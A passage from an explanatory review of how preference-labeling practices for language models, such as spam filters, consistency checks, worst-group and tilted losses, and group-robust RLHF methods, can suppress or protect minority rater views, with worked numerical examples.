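Most of the real spammers gave answers about as varied as those of honest raters. The minority who stood out had unusually low entropy, meaning they repeated the same answers. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that spammers tend to be less random than honest raters, while the filters assume they are more random. In DICES-350, this is partly true by definition, because one reason for removing a rater was giving every conversation the same label. Some of the "spammers" who looked honest may also have been honest, because other researchers had used their judgment to classify them as spammers, and no rater had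 admitted to it.

A newer filter, made for preference pairs, can also mistake taste for carelessness. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose learning from chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and click the better one. If one answer always comes from a stronger model, the chance that a user picks it is

0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

where μ is the share of attentive people who would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. With μ = 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62 percent of the time has an η of 0.5. A user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers, and picks them more than half the time, looks at least as careless as someone who clicks at random.

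Training with DPO on only the most attentive 80 percent of users produced a win rate against the untrained model that was 1 to 6 points higher than training on all users did. But the 400 users were simulated. A reward model made their attentive choices, and the rest of their choices were random. None of the users had minority preferences that the filter could remove.

### Answers that express no preference

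Some honest answers are not worth keeping because they don't reflect an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even attentive people often answer without having any preference. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random replies when they answered the same survey question months apart.

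Ghafouri and colleagues checked two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a contradiction when one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. A language model measured the similarity, with 1 for identical texts.

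| Dataset | Minimum similarity | Contradictory pairs | Rate for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.9 | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 0.7 | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Both overall rates are uncertain. In a robustness check on PRISM with the same threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 pairs and found contradictions in 54.9 percent, much closer to the median rater's rate.

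The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and two prompts with a similarity of 0.7 can ask for different things. One prompt asks how a middle school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its students. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, which looks like a sensible distinction. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In those three, the two scores differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time and by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

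The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. Another 14 were "constructed" preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

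The researchers sorted these cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. They also started from contradictions, so the 57 percent is a share of contradictory cases and does not show how common non-attitudes are overall. Raters scored the replies during longer conversations, which could also have affected how they judged the same words.

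Still, deleting that rater's three scores for a greeting would not remove anyone's opinion. This supports filtering, but with a different kind of filter from the three above. A non-attitude and a minority view can look identical until someone asks the same person again, as with the single anonymous labels in Pick-a-Pic. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget.

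Repeating questions would not catch the spammers Fleisig and colleagues could identify, because someone who always answers "safe" never contradicts themselves. A developer would also need some questions with known answers.

| Rater | Agreement with others | Same answer when asked again | Questions with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | often high | yes | fails some |
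| Clicks at random | low | no | fails some |
| Has no opinion about the item | low on that item | no | passes |
| Holds a minority view | low | yes | passes |

Agreement alone cannot identify the rater with a minority view, but the last two columns together can. They would still miss a rater who consistently reads the question differently.

### How a consistency filter changes harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what would happen to safety labels if developers removed inconsistent raters. For this they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

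inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

They interpret a ratio near 1 as weak or absent preferences. The half of the raters with the lower ratios scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half, whose ratios are higher, would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

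According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that drew five raters per prompt and used a cutoff score of 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two, but only the first result reflects removing inconsistent raters. Removing them would therefore flip about 11 percent of labels, which is still a large change for a filter meant to remove only noise.

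A high ratio may reflect real differences between prompts rather than noise, because Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to severe. Suppose one rater judges each request by its severity and gives scores from 10 to 90 in every theme, while another gives 80 to 100 to everything about children and 0 to 20 to everything about money. The first rater has a ratio of about 1 and the second about 0.03, so the filter would remove the first rater, who distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones. The measure may also produce part of the 13-point gap, since someone who treats every request on a sensitive subject as dangerous will tend to have both a low ratio and a high average.

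Some developers might want stricter labels. In 30 percent of the DICES-350 conversations, safety experts judged the conversation unsafe while the majority of raters judged it safe. The reverse happened in only 4 percent. A developer who prefers the stricter view can adopt it openly. If a consistency filter makes the labels stricter instead, people with more permissive views lose influence through what appears to be a quality check.

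These people would not form an obvious demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological traits predicted the ratio for 97 raters, and found no statistically significant effects. The largest difference, between women and men, was 0.04, compared with a typical ratio of around 0.9. A sample of this size could miss small effects but would probably reveal a large effect. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, so it is unknown whether the filter would improve one.

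### Which groups agree least with the majority

Filters based on agreement can affect groups unequally, though the known differences are small. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured each rater's agreement with the majority label, using kappa. In a dataset in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the averages were as follows.

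| Group | Average kappa with the majority label |
|---|---|
| White | 0.42 |
| Black | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 0.42 |
| Conservative | 0.40 |
| Liberal | 0.38 |

The gap between White and Black raters was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the political differences and the difference between men and women were not. The significant result needs some caution because the reported test implies about 2,390 data points, more than the number of raters in the dataset.

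Scores within each racial group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap between the groups' averages. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen White rater would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black rater in about 55 percent of pairs. But a filter removes the raters with the lowest scores, where a small difference in averages matters more. Removing everyone with a kappa below zero would exclude about 5 percent of the White raters and 9 percent of the Black raters.

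A stricter cutoff would remove many people from every group. About a third of the raters in this dataset had very low agreement with the majority. In another dataset, 27 of the 82 people who labeled emotions in text had a kappa below 0.3 for "disgust". A third of the raters were probably not spammers.

### What group membership says about a person

Developers might try to protect minority views by keeping the same number of raters from each demographic group. This works only if people's groups predict their opinions well. Inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy.

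In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much group membership adds to a model already trained on each person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States, about 22 per person. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each rater, so it could learn each rater's habits. They then added a layer for each group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

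The table shows how well each model predicted the labels given by men and women. F1 is a measure of accuracy, and here it weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally.

| Raters | No groups, F1 | Real gender groups, F1 | Random groups, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The real groups were no better than the random ones, and the differences were not statistically significant for any of the four attributes. Groups may still differ. A model that has seen 22 of a person's labels may already have learned anything it could infer from their gender. Groups might be more informative when a developer knows nothing else about a rater, when the text attacks the rater's own group, or when attributes act together. Orlikowski and colleagues tested only one attribute at a time.

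In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in harm scores, and 6.9 percent when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Much of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which raters' traits cannot explain, so traits account for a larger share of the disagreement between raters than these figures suggest. Most of that disagreement is probably still between people with similar recorded traits.

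A filter can remove a minority view from a dataset without changing the demographic balance of its raters. Suppose the raters include equal numbers of women and men, and 30 percent of each group share a minority view. If an agreement filter removes everyone with that view, the numbers of women and men are still equal. The developer could discover the loss by comparing the spread of answers before and after filtering, but only if they had kept the removed raters' answers.

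## Giving more weight to the group with the highest loss

Agreement filters, majority votes and noise-robust losses all reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Developers can instead give the most weight to the people whose choices a model predicts worst. An early argument for this concerned systems that retrain on their own users' data, such as speech recognizers. If a recognizer often misunderstands people with a certain accent, they may stop using it, and the next version learns from even fewer recordings of that accent.

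### How a minority can shrink between training rounds

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled this loop as a series of training rounds. In each round, the developer minimizes the average loss over the current users. Some users then leave, and new ones arrive:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

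As a group's loss rises, a smaller share of its members stay. A small group contributes little to the average loss, so the model fits it badly and more of its members leave.

In one of their examples, two groups want opposite values of a single number. The number could be a chatbot's setting for answer length, from −1 (short) to +1 (long). Each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and the value they want, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). At first, 700 users want short answers and 300 want long ones. Each round, 350 more who want short answers and 150 more who want long ones join. The average loss is lowest when the setting equals the average of the values users want, which is −0.4 in the first round.

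| Round | Users who want short answers | Users who want long answers | Setting | Short-answer users who stay | Long-answer users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | −0.40 | 70% | 14% |
| 2 | 838 | 192 | −0.63 | 87% | 7% |
| 3 | 1,079 | 164 | −0.74 | 93% | 5% |

By the third round, only 13 percent of users want long answers, although 30 percent of newcomers still do. A developer who looked only at current users would conclude that few people want long answers.

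With the setting at 0, both groups would have a loss of 1 and 37 percent of each would stay. The minority's share would remain at 30 percent, but the second round would have about 870 users instead of 1,030 because fewer majority users would stay.

Starting with groups of equal size does not prevent the problem. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that in this kind of example, a setting of 0 is unstable under average-loss training, so a small chance imbalance grows until the model mainly serves one group. They also simulated a classification task with two equally large groups, and in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

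### A worst-case loss that needs no group labels

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization. Instead of the average loss on the data P, the developer minimizes the highest average loss on any reweighted version Q that is close enough to P:

worst-case loss = maximum of E_Q[loss] over all Q within distance r of P

The distance is the average of (Q/P − 1)² over the data. To protect every group that makes up at least a share α of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues set r to (1/α − 1)². The allowed versions then include, for each such group, a dataset containing only that group, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's loss. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore limits the loss of every such group, even if nobody knows who belongs to it.

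This protection is loose. For α = 0.3, r is about 5.4, which also allows a version made up entirely of the worst-predicted 16 percent of examples. These may be hard cases scattered across every group rather than one group's data.

In practice, the developer picks a cutoff η and minimizes the average of (loss − η)², counting only examples with a loss above η. With η = 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.2 has no effect, and one with a loss of 2.0 has three times the weight of one with a loss of 1.0. Self-paced learning also uses a cutoff but keeps the examples with losses below it.

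Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocomplete. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions. For each mix, they trained one model on average loss and one on the robust loss. They then asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one of the models. The workers also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

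The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. For African-American English, the robust loss raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Workers' comments suggest they especially valued help with slang.

This is reasonable evidence that the robust loss improves a keyboard for a less common dialect. It is weaker evidence about people leaving, because nobody actually left. The researchers also assigned the dialects to workers, who did not necessarily speak them.

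### The same setting amplifies mistakes

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss examples may come from an adversary or from noise and "can easily resemble a minority group". They leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put the two aims on one scale. They replace the average loss with

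tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

and each example then influences training in proportion to e^(t × loss). At t = 0, this is the ordinary average. A positive t emphasizes examples with a high loss, and a negative t plays them down. At the extremes, only the highest or the lowest loss counts. The table shows the weights for three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0.

| t | Weight of each example with loss 0.2 | Weight of the example with loss 2.0 | Tilted loss |
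|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46% | 8% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 12% | 75% | 1.19 |

A developer would want t = −1 if the third example is a misclick, but t = 1 if it is the only label from someone with an unusual preference. The formula uses only the loss, which is the same in both cases.

We can work out what tilting would do to contested preference pairs. Let q be the share of labels for A and p the model's estimate of that share. An A label has a loss of −log p, so tilting multiplies its DPO weight by p^(−t). The two sides balance when

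q × p^(−t) × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × (1 − p)^(−t) × p

which gives

p / (1 − p) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/(1 + t))

for any t above −1. At −1 or below, a model that starts at 50 percent becomes certain of the majority's choice. A positive t moves the estimate towards an even split, which counteracts the exaggeration caused by a small β. The table compares the 70 to 30 pair with a pair on which everyone prefers A but a tenth of the labels are slips. As before, β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer.

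| t | Answers that are B, when 30% of people prefer B | Answers that are B, when nobody prefers B and 10% of labels are slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | practically none |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 16% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 30% | 10% |

At t = 9, the model gives the minority's answer exactly as often as people prefer it, but it also gives an answer that nobody wants 10 percent of the time. The compromise at t = 4 looks better only because slips are rarer than the minority's labels in this example. If 30 percent of the labels were slips, the two columns would be identical.

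An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same conflict on real data with artificial noise. They took an HIV-1 dataset in which one class was 20 times rarer than the other, randomly reshuffled 30 percent of the labels, and trained classifiers on it. The table gives accuracy on the rare class.

| Training method | Clean labels | 30% of labels reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50.3% | 24.0% |
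| Distributionally robust loss | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Focal loss | 80.6% | 56.5% |
| Tilting at two levels | 83.6% | 77.8% |

The robust loss improved accuracy on the rare class when the labels were clean but reduced it to almost zero when they were noisy. Tilting at two levels did much better because it handles label noise and class imbalance separately. With noisy labels, it uses a negative tilt within each class to give less weight to examples that are probably mislabeled, and a positive tilt between classes to protect the rare one.

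A developer could apply this to preferences by using groups of raters in place of classes. But the negative tilt would then suppress the ratings of anyone who disagrees with most of their own group, and most disagreement in the toxicity ratings was within groups.

### Why one reward cannot serve opposed groups

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or how they read the instructions. Like Halpern and colleagues, they find that ordinary training ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count.

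Suppose 60 percent of users want a short answer, 40 percent want a long one, and both groups find a medium one acceptable. The second and third columns show how much each group likes each answer.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Borda count | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
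| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The short answer has the highest Borda count, since 60 percent of people prefer it to either alternative. The medium answer is better on average and far better for the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify the answer with the highest average value.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

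They propose predicting a range of values for each answer and judging it by the low end of that range. To test this, they trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without showing the models which was which. They then gave the models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful behavior. One version of their model scored the harmful answer higher in 32 percent of the pairs when it used average values, but in only 13 percent when it used the lowest hundredth of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 percent. The method thus gives a low score to an answer that one group strongly dislikes, even though the training data doesn't identify the groups.

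Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a lower limit on how badly a single reward serves a group. They compare the model trained on everyone's preferences with one trained for that group alone. Under their assumptions, the group's shortfall is at least

constant × ε × (1 − group's share of the population) / β²

where ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of others. With two groups that make up 90 and 10 percent of the population, the minimum shortfall is nine times as large for the smaller group. More data cannot remove it, because the proof already assumes that the reward model has learned the average preference perfectly.

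Their method estimates several reward models by alternately guessing which group each rater belongs to and refitting the models. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards. In the example above, it would choose the medium answer, which neither group likes best. When the groups want opposite things, a single model still cannot serve them as well as two tailored models could.

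Their demonstration of the problem uses a milder conflict. For film reviews, a simulated majority preferred positive reviews and did not care about length, while a minority preferred short reviews and did not care about tone. Training with one reward produced very positive reviews that were not short. A review can easily be both positive and short, so this failure was avoidable and came from how the reward weighted the two preferences.

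### Adjusting the weights of known groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, bring worst-group training to DPO. Each prompt comes with a label for the rater's group, and training minimizes the highest of the groups' average losses. To do this, the method gives each group a weight and keeps updating it:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × group's loss)

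If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9, a step size of 1 changes the weights to 35 and 65 percent. If the losses stay the same, the second group's weight rises to 77 and then 86 percent over the next two updates. Unlike a tilted loss, which depends only on current losses, this method keeps increasing a group's weight for as long as its loss is higher. On survey data from several countries, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups and smaller differences in loss between groups.

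A high loss does not always mean that a model serves a group badly. If members of a group split 50 to 50 on every pair, the group's average loss cannot fall below 0.69, while a group that splits 95 to 5 can reach 0.20. Suppose their current losses are 0.69 and 0.60. The method keeps giving more weight to the first group, whose loss cannot fall further, even though the second group's loss could still fall by 0.40. Careless raters can also keep a group's loss high: if everyone in a group agrees but a fifth of their labels are mistakes, the loss cannot fall below 0.50.

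Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the related criticism that lowering the highest loss may still leave the other groups far from the best result they could have.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Most preference datasets do not record which group a rater belongs to. Weighting by a trait such as gender also does not help a minority view that is equally common among men and women, so researchers often infer groups from people's choices.

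Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, do this for a common form of reinforcement learning. Its abbreviation, GRPO, is the same as that of Ramesh and colleagues' method, but here a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt. Ordinary GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of the set. The personalized version uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences:

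advantage = (reward − cluster's average reward) / cluster's standard deviation

Suppose a cluster of users has an average reward of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and three new answers receive rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Ordinary GRPO discourages the first answer because it is the worst of the three. The personalized version encourages all three because each reward is at least one standard deviation above the cluster's average.

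In predicting which film a person would watch next, accuracy rose from 71.9 to 75.7 percent, but the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters of users narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Ordinary GRPO already compares answers written for the same user, so some of the gain may come from steadier training rather than from protecting minorities. However, assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, which shows that the clusters mattered.

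In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each inferred group. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One shared reward model predicted 46.9 percent of choices correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Separate models predicted 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

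Gopinadh and colleagues describe this as protecting minorities from a majority, but each group had 20 raters. The result shows that a single reward model handles conflicting tastes badly even when the groups are the same size. The researchers did not train a language model with the new rewards, so we don't know how they would affect a model's answers.

Inferring groups works only if people reveal their preferences consistently. A developer with one anonymous label per person can cluster only the prompts and answers, so the method may separate the data by topic instead of by preference.

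### What the majority gives up

Protecting the worst-served group usually makes the model worse for others. Li and colleagues prove that as t rises above zero, the highest loss falls or stays the same while the average loss rises or stays the same. The autocomplete experiment showed a small tradeoff of this kind.

Hashimoto and colleagues base their aim on the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which favors the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. They acknowledge the standard criticism that this is extremely risk-averse. Taken literally, the principle would justify a large loss for nine people in ten if it gave the tenth, who is worst off, a tiny gain. The economist John Harsanyi argued instead for maximizing total welfare, with gains counting for less when they go to people who are already well off. Giving moderately more weight to the group with the highest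 loss is closer to Harsanyi's view than to a strict worst-case rule.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested such a compromise. Each group keeps its data private and sends back only a reward for each of the model's answers. The method tracks each group's average reward over time and gives more weight to groups with lower averages, but never reduces a group's weight to zero. Two groups with past averages of 0.9 and 0.7 would get weights of 12 and 88 percent. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

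They trained three small language models to predict how people in different countries or US demographic groups answer survey questions. The worst-served group scored up to 28 percent higher than with plain averaging. In most tests, the average score was also higher than with a rule that followed only the worst-served group. That rule often did worse even for the group it was meant to help, perhaps because ignoring the other groups stalled learning. One exception was the smallest model on the US data, which had a higher average score with the worst-group rule, 0.82 against 0.78.

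These results may understate how much majorities lose. Where the gains on the country data were largest, the worst-served group scored 0.84 and the average was 0.86, so a single set of predictions fitted every country fairly well. It could not do so if the groups had opposite views. Another AI model also estimated each group's opinions, for both training and testing, and may have removed some of the differences between groups.

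The majority loses less if the model can give different people different answers. In the example about length, users who prefer short answers and users who prefer long ones could then both get what they want. This works for length or tone, but not when a developer has to choose one policy for everyone.

### Guarantees for each group

Brodkey and colleagues prove what a model that knows its users' groups can promise them. They measure failure by "distortion":

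distortion = group's welfare under its best fixed mix of answers / group's welfare under the trained model

Welfare is the average value, from 0 to 1, that people get from the answers. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group's best fixed mix would give its members 25 percent more welfare. Calculating that mix requires knowing how much everyone likes each answer, but the model learns only from comparisons.

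Their method, GLHF, keeps a separate mix of answers for each group on a list drawn up in advance. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted combination of those mixes, and each new comparison updates all of that person's groups. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most

(s/2) × (e^s + 1) / (e^s − 1)

where s measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences. This limit is 1.08 at s = 1, about 2.1 at s = 4 and 5 at s = 10. Surprisingly, more reliable choices make the guarantee weaker. When people waver between answers that they like about equally, the share who choose each one reveals how strongly they feel. If everyone always picks their favorite, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a lower limit in every case, although the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members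 share a favorite answer.

They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The six overlapping groups included one containing everyone and others based on age, coffee expertise and whether people worked from home.

| How the coffee was chosen | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF, using group membership | 1.08 |
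| At random | 1.12 |
| One mix for everyone, trained on the same people | 1.28 |

Training one mix for everyone raised average welfare but left the worst-served group worse off than random coffees would have. The researchers chose the groups partly because some had unusual tastes, so the benefit could be smaller for other groups. In a second study, an AI model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with one mix for everyone.

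### Small groups and noisy estimates

A small group provides few labels, so its measured loss is unreliable. If the true split within a group is 70 to 30, an estimate from 20 labels has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from 200 labels has about 3. Giving the 20 labels ten times the weight makes any mistakes among them ten times as influential without making the estimate more accurate. The possible error in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee also shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so it is about five times as large for a group with 1 percent of the raters as for one with 25 percent.

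In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) found that this can make worst-group training counterproductive. They trained language models to identify nine kinds of communication, some very rare, in messages between patients and clinicians. Standard worst-group training lowered accuracy on the main labels by an average of 1.9 points in the three smaller models. Their version averages each group's loss over time, gives extra weight only to groups that remain difficult and never reduces the weight of easy groups. It improved accuracy for all four model sizes. The groups were types of message rather than types of people, but a few unlucky batches could distort preference training in the same way.

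Developers can also collect more labels from the people whose preferences a model predicts least accurately. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues start with AI-predicted labels for each person and choose which to replace with human labels. Their formula favors people whose preferences the AI predicts badly, and developers can give chosen groups extra priority. In the paper's test setting, improving the labels of someone with an accuracy score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone with a score of 0.9.

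With human labels for a fifth of the comparisons, the trained models closed 75 to 86 percent of the performance gap between using only AI labels and using only human ones. The "people" in this experiment were synthetic personas, so it does not show how well the approach would work with real raters. Collecting new labels does avoid the main weakness of reweighting, because it adds information about a group instead of amplifying what the developer already has.

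### When the worst-served group wants something others reject

A high loss does not show that a preference deserves more influence. If a few raters consistently preferred insulting answers, a model trained on everyone's labels would predict their choices badly, and worst-group training would give them the most weight. Repeating questions would not expose these raters, because they would answer as consistently as any sincere minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". They also point out that raters can sometimes gain influence by misreporting what they want. Worst-group training would give raters another reason to misreport, because it gives more weight to groups the model serves badly.

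Developers can limit this by deciding before training which groups to protect and which answers to rule out. Brodkey and colleagues' method uses a fixed list of groups and limits how far the model's answers can move from a reference mix. If the reference mix rarely includes insults, no group can make them common. That limit would also hold back a legitimate preference that the reference model rarely satisfies, such as a taste for very blunt criticism.

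Personalized answers don't fully solve the problem either. Giving long answers to a user who likes them affects nobody else, but helping a user harass a neighbor harms the neighbor. Wang and colleagues add that giving people answers that match their existing views may reduce their exposure to other perspectives and increase polarization. They suggest letting users see and change the preference group the system assigns them to, and giving everyone consistent answers to factual and safety-critical questions.
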